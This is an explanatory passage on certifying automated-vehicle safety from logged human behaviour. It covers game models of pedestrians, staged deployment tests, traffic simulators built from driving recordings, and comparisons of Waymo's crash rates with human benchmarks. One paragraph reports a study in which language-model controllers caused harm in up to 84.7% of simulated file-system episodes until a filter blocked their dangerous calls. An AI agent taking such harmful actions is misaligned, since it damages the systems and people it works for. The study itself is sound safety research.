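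The effects of people's behavior are rarely easy to separate from the physics. If pedestrians step out closer to the vehicle, braking fails more often even though the brakes haven't changed. Recording the distance at which each encounter begins helps, because braking from a known distance and speed is mostly physics. The engineer then allows a wider range only for the probabilities of the different distances. But the 2,000 recorded brakings then have to cover several states instead of one.

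### Treating other people as a second player

An engineer who can't justify any particular number can instead list what other people could do and bound the worst case. The usual model is a *stochastic game*, an MDP in which a second player picks the actions in some states.

Robust value iteration already has such an opponent, who picks one of the allowed rows after each action. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* compares this opponent with a player in a stochastic game, who may also randomise and remember earlier moves, whereas a robust MDP normally fixes the rows once. This difference doesn't change the worst-case discounted total when the sets of rows are closed and bounded, because some worst opponent always picks the same row for the same state-action pair. Pedestrians who remember earlier moves therefore can't push the risk above the bound, as long as every response stays within the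 allowed rows.

The second player can also choose between recognisable actions. Suppose the logs show a pedestrian at the kerb in 40% of "go" episodes, and a quarter of these pedestrians step out. In the worst response, all of them step out, so the probability of "near" is 0.4 and the certificate is 0.407 × 0.0154, or about 0.63%. This is higher than 0.47%, but the engineer no longer has to guess how much more often people will step out. The bound still assumes that no more people come to the kerb than before.

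In *Synthesis for Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Chen, Kwiatkowska and colleagues model urban driving as a game that the car plays against its environment, with probabilities for hazards where statistics are available. From road maps of English villages, they computed driving strategies that trade the chance of arriving without an accident against the quality of the roads. Their method extends PRISM-games, a tool for verifying stochastic games. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche describe the tool in detail in *PRISM-games* (2017). In these games the players take turns, but a driver and a pedestrian often decide at the same moment. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) covers simultaneous choices and allows for transition probabilities that are uncertain because they come from limited data.

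In a game, the data must also cover the second player's actions. Ashok and colleagues give PAC bounds for games with unknown probabilities, but they assume that the engineer can choose the opponent's actions during sampling or that the opponent plays fairly. Otherwise the opponent could avoid the most damaging action during sampling, and the data would contain no record of its effects. Pedestrians can leave the same gap unintentionally. If nobody ever stepped out five metres in front of the human driver, the logs contain no braking from that distance. The empty row then counts as a crash, and the worst-case bound rises to about 41%. To get a useful bound, the engineer has to assume that nobody steps out within the stopping distance, and the certificate holds only under that assumption.

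Real pedestrians want to cross without being hit, so giving them this goal in a model can lead to a tighter bound. UC Santa Cruz describes Adam Millard-Ball's model, which treats yielding at crosswalks as a game of chicken. The model suggests that pedestrians could step out with impunity because automated vehicles avoid risk by design. This is the response assumed at the crossing, and it involves no hostility. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) reports an experiment with a physical vehicle, in which pedestrians' yielding followed the S-shaped curve predicted by a sequential version of the game. The result supports the form of the model, but an experiment in a controlled setting can't show how often people will step out on a street where they meet such vehicles every day.

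*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) presents a method for systems that combine people and machines. The method learns a model of the human, puts it into a game and computes a strategy for the automation. The strategy is guaranteed to meet its objectives if the human behaves as the model describes. Because the model is coarse, the method includes a later step to validate the automation and adapt it if necessary.

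### Learning the response from several deployments

The engineer can also measure the response by deploying several controllers that differ in how often they go. Suppose the probability of "near" rises in a straight line, from 0.1 when the vehicle goes in 2% of episodes to 0.3 when it always goes. With a controller that goes in 25% of episodes, the probability would be 0.147. That measurement and a million logged episodes from the human driver determine the line, which predicts the probability when the vehicle always goes.

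The prediction multiplies any measurement error at the 25% controller by about 4.3. To predict the probability of "near" to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about 3,800 "go" episodes, or 15,000 episodes in total. With a controller that goes in only 10% of episodes, the factor is 12, and the engineer needs about 1.9 million episodes. Cautious deployments are therefore a poor basis for predicting the response to a large change.

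The straight line is also an assumption, which a third deployment can test between the measured points but not beyond them. In one of Mandal's examples, an action becomes worse once the policy uses it at least half the time, so data from controllers that use it less often would show no response.

Outside changes between deployments, such as roadworks or a new school nearby, could also raise the probability of "near". Lee and Zrnic study a method for predictive models under such changes, which deploys slightly altered versions of the model and learns from how the data change. Its guarantee requires the average loss, including the response, to be a convex function of the model's parameters in every round. The guarantee also weakens as outside conditions change more.

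### Staged deployment as a measurement

Companies often release a new product feature to a few users first and then to more. An engineer can use the same procedure to test controller-independence:

1. Run the new controller in a small, randomly chosen share of episodes, and leave the rest to the human driver.
2. Estimate the rows that involve people again, using only the new controller's episodes.
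3. Test whether these rows differ from the logged ones.
4. Compute the certificate again with the new estimates, and increase the share only if it is low enough.

The number of episodes depends on the smallest change worth detecting. Suppose the engineer wants to notice a rise in the probability of "near" from p₀ = 0.1 to p₁ = 0.15, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the rise. The usual formula for a one-sided test gives

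n = (1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.645 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 467.

Since 0.1 is an estimate from a million logged episodes, the engineer needs slightly more, about 480. If the new controller runs in 1% of episodes, the trial takes 48,000 episodes, and the new controller would cause about 0.5 crashes on average if nothing changes. A jump to 0.3 would show after about 40 episodes. With the original 10,000 logged episodes, which contain 200 uses of "go", even an unlimited trial would detect a rise to 0.15 only about three times in four, because the estimate of the old probability is too uncertain.

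Checking the rows that lead directly to a crash takes far more data. To notice that braking fails 3% of the time instead of 1%, the engineer needs about 500 brakings, which takes about 5,000 "go" episodes. Close encounters are therefore a useful early warning, but they don't show whether braking has become less reliable.

Passing the test doesn't prove that nothing has changed, so the engineer should still do the fourth step. If 48 of the 480 episodes lead to "near", the upper limit on the probability of "near" is 0.130. Multiplying this by the old limit on braking gives a certificate of about 0.20%, compared with 0.16% from the logs alone. If 72 episodes lead to "near", the certificate is about 0.29%, and the engineer should not expand.

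To rule out causes unrelated to the controller, the engineer can compare the new controller with human-driven episodes from the same weeks. In a trial of 48,000 episodes, the human driver would go only about 950 times, so the chance of detecting a rise to 0.15 falls to a little under 90%. A difference could also mean that the human driver goes only when the gap is wide, and the state doesn't record the gap's width. In either case, the logged row doesn't apply to the new controller.

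Baheri and Wei tried different controllers in their simulated file system, which should not respond to the choice of controller. They built a filter from a scripted agent's logs, then ran that agent and six language-model controllers with it for 150 episodes each. Without the filter, the controllers caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes, depending on the controller. With the filter, none caused any harm, which bounds the average rate of harm at 0.29% with 95% confidence. The lack of harm doesn't show that the transition probabilities stayed the same, because the filter blocked the dangerous calls.

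### Responses that a small trial can't show

A small trial works if pedestrians recognise the new vehicle and respond to it individually, as Mandal assumes. But pedestrians may be unable to tell the vehicles apart, and may instead respond to how vehicles behave on average.

Suppose the probability of "near" rises by 0.2 times the share of vehicles that run the new controller. At a share of 1%, it rises from 0.1 to 0.102, and detecting that takes about 250,000 "go" episodes. The rise would almost certainly go undetected in a trial with 480 episodes, although full deployment would raise the probability to 0.3. Comparing the new controller with human drivers on the same streets doesn't reveal the rise at any share, because pedestrians step out more often in front of both. The engineer has to compare those streets with similar ones that have few or no automated vehicles.

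In *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2022) show such an effect in a staged release at LinkedIn. The measured benefit of a new feature shrank as more competing participants in a marketplace received it. The researchers consider competition a plausible cause, since a participant gains less from a feature when its rivals also have it.

One test can detect whether participants affect each other even if we don't know how. It takes participants whose own treatment stayed the same between two stages and checks whether the treatment of related participants predicts the change in their results. It then shuffles the other participants' treatments many times to measure how strong a link chance alone would produce. In traffic, an engineer could check whether close encounters increase at crossings that only human drivers use in both stages when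 neighbouring crossings get more automated vehicles. A poor guess about which crossings influence each other makes the test less sensitive but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that researchers also use staged releases to estimate the effect of a full release. Its method compares algorithms that learn from shared data, and uses changes in overall performance as the share grows to judge when a comparison correctly identifies the better algorithm. Similarly, the engineer should track the total number of close encounters on a street as well as the difference between the two kinds of driver.

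If the engineer combines stages with row-wise widening, they only have to assume a limit on the response to the next expansion. After the trial with 48 close encounters, the limit on "near" is 0.130. If the engineer assumes that the next expansion adds at most 0.05, the certificate for that stage is about 0.28%. The logs from that stage then show whether the assumption held and provide a new limit for the next. A sudden jump in "near" to 0.3 would make the certificate false, but the engineer would detect it after about 40 "go" episodes, with an expected 0.12 crashes. Detection is this quick only if pedestrians change their behaviour immediately. If their habits take months to change, each stage has to last at least that long.

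## Building models of traffic from recorded human driving

A staged release can measure how people respond to a new controller, but only once the controller is on the road among them. Before that, companies and researchers test controllers in simulated traffic, much of it built from recordings of human driving. The log from the crossing showed what happens to a vehicle after it goes or brakes, whereas a traffic model uses the recorded people as the other road users and bases the automated vehicle's transition probabilities on their behavior.

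### What the recordings contain

In an instrumented-car study, volunteers drive cars fitted with cameras and motion sensors. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes one with 29 cars, most of them Teslas. The Safety Pilot Model Deployment in Ann Arbor, Michigan, is much larger. Other recordings come from drones that film a stretch of road from above, and software extracts the path of every vehicle. The highD dataset, from German motorways, is a widely used example. Companies that operate automated vehicles also release fleet logs, such as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

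| Recording | What it contains | Size | Who chose the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | Motion, location, video of the road, the cabin and the driver's face | 122 drivers, 511,638 miles | Volunteers, often with driver assistance switched on |
| Safety Pilot | Speed, distance to neighbouring vehicles and lane markings | 2,842 vehicles, 34.9 million miles; 98 vehicles with full recording equipment | Volunteers |
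| highD | Paths of all vehicles on a stretch of road | About 110,000 vehicles, 45,000 km | Drivers unaware of the recording |
| Waymo Open Motion | Paths of everything the car's sensors detect, in 20-second scenes | About 570 hours | Company software or a test driver in the recording car, ordinary drivers around it |

In the MIT study, the logging policy is a person and an assistance system together, so its records don't show how the person would drive alone. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, prefer drone recordings because people who know they are being recorded may drive differently. But drone recordings don't show where a driver is looking, which a face camera can record. Waymo picked scenes from its fleet logs that contain interactions between road users, so counting these interactions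 in the selected scenes would overstate how often they occur.

### From recordings to simulated traffic

*Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) models a three-lane highway using the Safety Pilot data and a second Michigan study, in which 108 people each drove an instrumented car for six weeks.

1. *Select.* Keep only driving in daylight, on dry roads, at 20 to 40 metres per second. This left about 8,200 hours.
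2. *Sort.* Assign each moment to one of six situations: driving freely, following another vehicle, or one of four kinds of lane change.
3. *Count.* Divide speeds and distances into small steps, and do the same for the driver's options. These are a lane change to the left, one to the right, and 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The frequency of each action in each state, smoothed over neighbouring states, is the estimate of its probability.
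4. *Simulate.* At every time step, let each vehicle draw an action from the distribution for its state.

The result is a plug-in model of human drivers. Its individual steps looked plausible, but small errors accumulated over 15 simulated minutes. Yan and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance for vehicle speeds was 0.786.

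Their correction uses the *stationary distribution*, the share of time that a Markov chain spends in each state in the long run. Suppose drivers have only two speeds, slow and fast, and the true probability of switching is 10% per step in either direction. They then spend half their time at each speed. If limited or noisy data give estimates of 12% for speeding up and 8% for slowing down, the simulated drivers will be fast 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 60% of the time. The optimiser finds the smallest change to the estimated probabilities that restores the recorded share of 50%, which in this case makes both 10%.

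In general, the optimiser chooses action probabilities F as close as possible to the counted ones, subject to

π\*ᵀ P(F) = π\*ᵀ,

where π\* is the recorded distribution of states and P(F) the transition table that F produces. Because π\* is fixed, the constraint is linear in F, and a standard solver can handle it quickly. The correction reduced the Hellinger distance for speeds to 0.147. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, scored between 0.63 and 0.76 with two established driver models.

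However, correcting the model to match the stationary distribution doesn't show how abruptly drivers change speed, which matters greatly for crashes. Switching probabilities of 1% in each direction would also give a share of 50%. The model also gives all drivers the same habits, so it contains no persistently aggressive ones.

Yan and colleagues then tested an automated driving controller in 5 million runs of 400 metres. It crashed 276 times in their simulated traffic and never in SUMO's, whose driver models are designed to avoid crashes.

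### Getting the crash rate right

Later models replace the counts with neural networks. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) trained a network called NeuralNDE on vehicle paths at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor. It predicts the next actions of all vehicles jointly from their recent movements. On its own, the network produced far too many crashes because its training data contained few dangerous moments. The researchers added a component that detects imminent conflicts and usually corrects them, but lets each one proceed with a certain probability. They adjusted that probability until the simulated crashes matched police reports.

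The simulated roundabout had one crash per 8,000 km, compared with one per 8,300 km in reality. The researchers set the acceptance probability to match the real crash rate, so the agreement confirms that the adjustment worked, but the simulated rate isn't a prediction.

Other researchers add human error explicitly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), simulated drivers sometimes fail to notice another vehicle, and the probability of each kind of lapse comes from several years of Michigan crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes calibrating these probabilities iteratively, because the crash rate is proportional to them only for small changes.

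A simulator that reproduces the crash rate of human drivers can still give the wrong rate for an automated vehicle. For example, half of the human crashes at a junction might come from drivers looking away and half from drivers misjudging a gap. The risk to a vehicle that never looks away would still depend on how other drivers judge gaps, so a simulator with the right total but the wrong mix of causes would give the wrong risk for that vehicle.

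### Making rare crashes frequent

Even a perfect simulator needs many runs to produce enough crashes. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated 2,000 km of ordinary highway traffic and saw no crashes or close cut-ins. To reduce the number of runs needed, they apply importance sampling to a single neighbouring vehicle at critical moments.

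At each step, the method calculates the *criticality* of each manoeuvre a neighbouring vehicle could make by multiplying the manoeuvre's natural probability by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the vehicle under test. The neighbour with the highest total criticality then draws its manoeuvre from the natural distribution with probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to criticality.

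Suppose a neighbouring car has a 0.001 chance of cutting in, and none of its other possible actions is dangerous. With ε = 0.5, it now cuts in with probability 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 = 0.5005. If it cuts in and a crash follows, the crash is given a weight of 0.001 / 0.5005, or about 0.002. If it doesn't cut in, the run has a weight of 2.

These weights avoid two problems of reweighted logs. The tester controls the simulated drivers and so knows both sets of action probabilities exactly. The method also intervenes only about 6.5 times per mile, so a 400-metre run has fewer than two altered decisions on average and the products of weights stay small.

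Feng and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate a controller's crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. Their method reduced the number from 43.9 million to 87,400 for a controller built from standard driver models, and from 141 million to 23,200 for one trained by reinforcement learning. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a later simulator that uses a learned version of the method, claims a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

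The weights correct only for the tester's changes, so the result converges to the crash rate in the simulator's natural traffic, including any errors in that traffic. Those errors can be large. The controller that Yan and colleagues tested crashed about once every 4,500 miles. Feng and colleagues tested one built from the same two driver models, in a closely related simulator, and it crashed once every 513,000 miles. Differences between the settings may explain some of this factor of 114. But both simulators reproduced recorded speeds and distances well, so matching them is weak evidence that a simulated crash rate is right.

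### Verifying against a learned driver

Formal verification bounds the worst case over a set of models, whereas testing estimates an average over simulated traffic. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior*, Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues applied verification to a model of the driver, using over an hour of data from several people in a driving simulator, some of whom answered calls and texts while driving.

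The researchers grouped moments of driving by the road ahead and the driver's posture, and counted how often the steering in each group kept the car in its lane, moved it to the next lane or took it off the road. They linked these groups into a Markov chain for a road with a right and a left turn. A model checker then computed bounds on probabilities, such as the probability that a distracted driver leaves the road. The researchers report that the method correctly predicted how driving differed between attentive and distracted drivers. These results come from a driving simulator, where leaving the road causes no injuries.

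The simpler of their two methods for computing intervals ignores the number of records, which can undermine a guarantee based on those intervals. For an observed frequency p₀ and a confidence level CL, the interval runs from CL × p₀ to (2 − CL) × p₀. At 95%, a frequency of 0.1 gives 0.095 to 0.105, whether it comes from ten records or ten million. The exact 95% interval for 20 events in 200 records is about 0.06 to 0.15. An event missing from the data gets an interval from 0 to 0, so it is treated as impossible, as in the plug-in model.

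In *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) verify a controller by learning a boundary around the behaviour that other drivers show in each situation, without estimating probabilities for that behaviour. A program searches for behaviour inside the boundary that makes the controller fail. They then tighten the boundary to exclude it, as long as every recorded behaviour stays inside. They applied this method to an automated lane change next to a human driver, using data from real roads.

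The method doesn't consider dangerous behaviour that is missing from the logs. A theorem limits the resulting error. With 10 features and 10,000 independent records, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 0.2% of new records fall outside the boundary. However, successive moments of one drive are far from independent. The theorem also assumes that new records come from the same distribution as the old ones, so it relies on controller-independence.

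### How many miles would be enough

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far an automated fleet would have to drive to prove its safety on the road. Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has a rate of λ deaths per mile, the probability of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than the human one, this probability must be at most 5% at the human rate:

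n = ln(20) / λ = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. If one death occurs in that distance, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of completing the first 275 million miles without a death. Strictly, the count has to start again if a software update changes the controller.

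Human logs can't replace these miles, because they describe a different controller. They are also too small to contain many of these events. At the average rate, the 34.9 million Safety Pilot miles would include 0.4 deaths. Crashes of any kind are more common, at about one per 479,000 miles on American highways according to Feng and colleagues. At 30 metres per second, the 8,200 hours behind the highway model amount to about 550,000 miles, which would include about one crash on average.

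Logs contain few near-crash states because drivers avoid them. A lane change between two other vehicles depends on three speeds and two gaps. If each speed has 20 steps and each gap 50, there are 20 million combinations, and Feng and colleagues found 14,000 lane changes of all kinds in their data. Smoothing fills in some of the missing states by assuming that drivers behave alike in neighbouring states. For states that still have no data, Yan and colleagues use standard driver models. These were designed for crash-free traffic, so the resulting traffic model assumes safe driving in those states. A more cautious approach would count each state without data as a crash.

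An automated vehicle may also create situations that people rarely do. If a sensor fails and the vehicle stops in a clear lane, the model has to predict how the drivers behind it react. The highway data can't contain this, because step 1 removed everything slower than 20 m/s (45 mph). The simulated drivers also can't brake harder than 4 m/s², although a person in an emergency would.

### The tails of human behaviour

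Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that larger datasets won't settle what drivers do in rare cases. Many controllers predict a tube around another car's likely path and plan to stay out of it. If the car has a 0.001 probability of leaving its tube in any ten seconds, it will leave about once every three hours. Cheng and colleagues estimate that human drivers achieve a probability below 10⁻⁷ and conclude that automated systems need 10⁻⁸, or one violation in about 32 years of continuous driving. The published methods they surveyed went no lower than 0.001.

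The common prediction models were tested on highD under favourable conditions, with close matches in the training data for every test situation and each car's target lane given to the models. Gaussian models predicted violations reasonably well down to δ = 0.01 and badly below that, and mixtures of several Gaussians did no better. A method that reads the limits directly from the data avoided the error of assuming a particular distribution, but halving the smallest δ it could predict accurately took about twice as much data. If this trend continued, reaching δ = 10⁻⁸ would take trillions of kilometres of driving data, comparable with the 5 trillion kilometres that all American vehicles drove in 2018.

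This figure extrapolates over several orders of magnitude, and it applies to *learning* a tube. Checking one fixed tube takes about 3/δ, or 300 million, independent ten-second trajectories without a violation. At 30 metres per second that is 90 million km, which is far but not impossible. However, a fixed tube wide enough to pass this check might extend into the next lane and leave the controller no room to drive. Cheng and colleagues propose replacing the missing data with rules that people can be assumed to follow, such as not pretending to yield and then speeding up.

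The alternative is an assumption about the shape of the tail. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, use a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration, and then study how far the actual value strays from the prediction. They measure this in standard deviations. The probability of straying by more than σ fits

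δ(σ) = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k),

with a scale a and a negative exponent k. With the values for one highD location, a = 2.21 and k = −0.223, deviations beyond five standard deviations have a probability of 0.5%. A Gaussian gives 0.00006%. Across all their datasets from human and automated vehicles, the Gaussian underestimated such deviations by a factor of 71,000 on average, while the power law came within about 12%. In simulation, the power law also produced crash rates consistent with real statistics, without the kind of correction that NeuralNDE needs.

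The fit is convincing in the range the data cover, but verification depends on the range beyond it. At two other highD locations, the fitted curves give probabilities of 1.4% and 1.6% for deviations beyond five standard deviations, but 1 in 9,200 and 1 in 630 for deviations beyond twenty. Curves that nearly agree where records are plentiful can differ fifteenfold further out, and the logs contain little evidence of which is right.

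### Replaying logs and simulating reactions

The simplest simulation puts the new controller into a recorded scene and moves every other vehicle exactly as in the recording. This *log replay* uses real human behaviour, but those humans were responding to the original driver. If the controller brakes earlier than that driver did, the recorded car behind drives into it, and the test records a crash that a real person would have avoided. If the controller pushes into a gap, a car that yielded to the original driver yields again, even if its driver would not have yielded to the controller. Replay can therefore make a controller look worse or better than it is. A *reactive* simulation replaces the recorded vehicles with driver models that respond to the controller.

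Daniel Dauner and colleagues reported scores for both kinds of simulation in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), using nuPlan, a benchmark that rates driving from 0 to 100. Their rule-based planner scored 93 in replayed traffic and 92 in reactive traffic. When they made the test vehicle repeat the human driver's recorded path, it scored 94 in replayed traffic but 80 in reactive traffic. The path had worked on the real road, but in the reactive test the other vehicles no longer moved as they had around the human driver, and a fixed path can't adapt to them.

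The 14-point difference partly measures how far the simulated drivers depart from real ones, so reactive simulation is better only if its driver model is good. Siebinga and colleagues checked a driver model from an existing controller against recorded highway driving, and it chose the right kind of manoeuvre, such as following or changing lanes, in only 40% of its predictions. Better models learn drivers' reactions from larger recordings, but those recordings mostly show people reacting to other people. NeuralNDE's developers note that drivers might behave differently around an automated vehicle, in which case the model might need further development.

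## Do people drive the same way around automated vehicles?

A traffic model learned from human drivers describes the traffic around an automated vehicle only if people treat automated and human-driven vehicles alike. Researchers can test this by comparing how people behave near each kind in the same situation. Matching the situations is difficult because an automated car usually leaves more room, drives more cautiously and carries visible sensors. If people respond only to the extra room, a model that includes distances and speeds can describe their response, though the logs may contain few such situations. If they respond to the fact that the vehicle is automated, or to its reputation for giving way, the transition probabilities differ and controller-independence fails.

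One study design isolates the effect of a car's automated appearance on how other people behave. The same person drives the same car, sometimes as an ordinary driver and sometimes hidden from view with the car marked as automated. Any change in their behaviour then comes from what they see. A field test with a real automated car also captures the response to its driving style, but it can't separate that response from the effect of its appearance.

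### Following and cutting in

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) summarises three earlier studies in which people left less room around an automated car. Rahmati and colleagues (2019) found significantly shorter following distances behind an instrumented automated vehicle than behind a human-driven one. Wen and colleagues (2022) found shorter time headways, the time by which one vehicle trails another, in recordings of people following Waymo's cars. In a field experiment, Soni and colleagues (2022) found shorter headways and also smaller critical gaps, the smallest gaps drivers will accept. They attributed this to drivers exploiting the automated car's defensive driving style.

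Alhuraish and colleagues searched 25,906 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for cut-ins, in which a driver moves into the lane just ahead of another vehicle. They looked for cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car that recorded the scene and ahead of human-driven cars nearby.

| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
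| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

The difference in medians is highly statistically significant but modest. If one cut-in is picked at random from each group, the gap ahead of the Waymo is smaller about 57% of the time. But gaps under 5 m, the most dangerous ones, were rarer ahead of the Waymo. A simulator built from the human data would therefore produce too few fairly close cut-ins and too many extremely close ones.

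The paper has problems that make the exact figures doubtful. Its median for the smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.10 m, which is larger than the median gap on entry, even though the manoeuvre includes the entry. It also treats the higher speed of drivers who cut in ahead of the Waymo as a sign that they close in on it, but in 91.4% of these cases they were at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was steady or growing. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that some of the openings may exist because the Waymo leaves more space. Waymo also selected the scenes for the interactions in them, and may have selected those involving its own car differently.

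Automated trucks seem to have a different effect. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) describes a driving-simulator experiment that varied the share of automated trucks and the layout of lanes reserved for automated vehicles. When the share of automated trucks was higher, drivers spent 18.1% of their following time at short gaps, compared with 28.5% when it was lower. Letting the preferred time gap vary by driver improved the study's model of car-following, but letting it vary by type of leading vehicle did not. The study therefore found no sign that drivers follow a truck by a different rule, though they did choose differently whether to follow one and how closely.

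The truck result is uncertain because naturalistic studies of light trucks report the opposite difference in gaps. The simulator experiment also covered only close following at motorway speeds. Even so, it shows why a single correction factor for people near automated vehicles is a poor idea. Differences between drivers were larger than every experimental effect, and desired time gaps varied more between episodes for the same driver than between drivers.

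### Pedestrians and vehicles that always yield

There is a strong theoretical reason to expect pedestrians to behave differently around automated vehicles, but weaker evidence that they do. Adam Millard-Ball's game of chicken, described earlier, implies that people will step out in front of a vehicle that always yields. The same reasoning applies to a vehicle that nearly always yields. Let b be the benefit of not having to wait, c the harm of being hit, and q the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the vehicle fails to stop. Stepping out is worthwhile if b > qc, or q < b/c. If being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian who thinks that one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop will wait, but will step out in front of an automated car if they think that only one in 100,000 would fail.

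The response depends on what pedestrians believe, so it may appear only after they have met many such vehicles. The physical-vehicle experiment described earlier couldn't test for a delayed response.

Crash records can't settle the question either. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports that the company's driverless cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have had 93. The rate of such crashes is the rate of dangerous encounters multiplied by the chance that an encounter ends in a crash. If pedestrians step out equally often in front of both, a Waymo is about 13 times less likely than a human driver to hit someone who does. If they step out three times as often in front of a Waymo, it is about 40 times less likely. Both explanations fit the 7 crashes, and we would need a count of encounters to know which is right.

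### What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. The reductions differ widely by type of crash.

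| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the benchmark's. The page doesn't separate crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead from those in which another driver hit the Waymo. The latest peer-reviewed version of the comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and also found the largest reduction at intersections.

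The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, also compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, and mileage that Waymo publishes. Companies have to report even a scraped bumper, whereas human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read 736 crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 159 crashes. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of these in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

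Per mile, other drivers ran into Waymos from behind in two-vehicle crashes 40% less often than they ran into human-driven cars, with a 95% interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. These crashes made up 13 of the 64 Waymo crashes, or 20%, compared with 11% for human drivers, because other crashes fell even more. In particular, Waymos hit the car ahead only twice, a reduction of 91%. The larger share therefore doesn't by itself show that people misjudge how an automated car brakes.

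Most companies don't publish their mileage, so researchers can't compute their crash rates. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) instead compared the mix of crash types for all operators. In rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, the automated vehicle hit the other car about once for every eight times that another car hit it. For human drivers the two counts are equal, because every such crash has one striking car and one struck car. Excluding the operator with the most crashes gave a similar ratio, though with a wider interval. A driving style that provokes other cars to hit the automated vehicle from behind would also lower this ratio. The lower rate in the study by Teoh and colleagues is evidence against that explanation for Waymo, but there is no similar check for the other operators.

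### The benchmark and its critics

Comparisons with human drivers depend on which drivers serve as the standard. Waymo uses police-reported crashes on the kinds of road its cars use, weighted towards the parts of each city where they drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. Teoh and colleagues use whole urban areas and make no such correction. The table shows the human injury crash rates per million miles from both sources, and the effect of applying Waymo's correction to the second.

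| City | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues | Teoh and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.36 | 2.00 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.75 | 2.57 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.28 | 1.88 |

The correction explains almost the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but a factor of 3.6 remains in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues note that their San Francisco area includes Oakland and other places outside the streets Waymo served, which probably makes their human rate too low for a fair comparison. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco ranges from 35% for all police-reportable crashes to 90% for injury crashes, depending on the benchmark and the kind of crash. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistent police reporting.

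An average that includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers is also a low standard, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't make a vehicle "safe". In simulated conflicts, Waymo has used a more demanding benchmark, a sober and attentive driver, but it can't compute a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they cover. Usable data do exist for drivers of newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, which reviewed the evidence in 2026, reports that Waymo's rate of bodily-injury insurance claims over 25.3 million miles was 92% below that of all drivers and 90% below that of drivers in the latest cars. Better vehicles therefore explain little of the gap.

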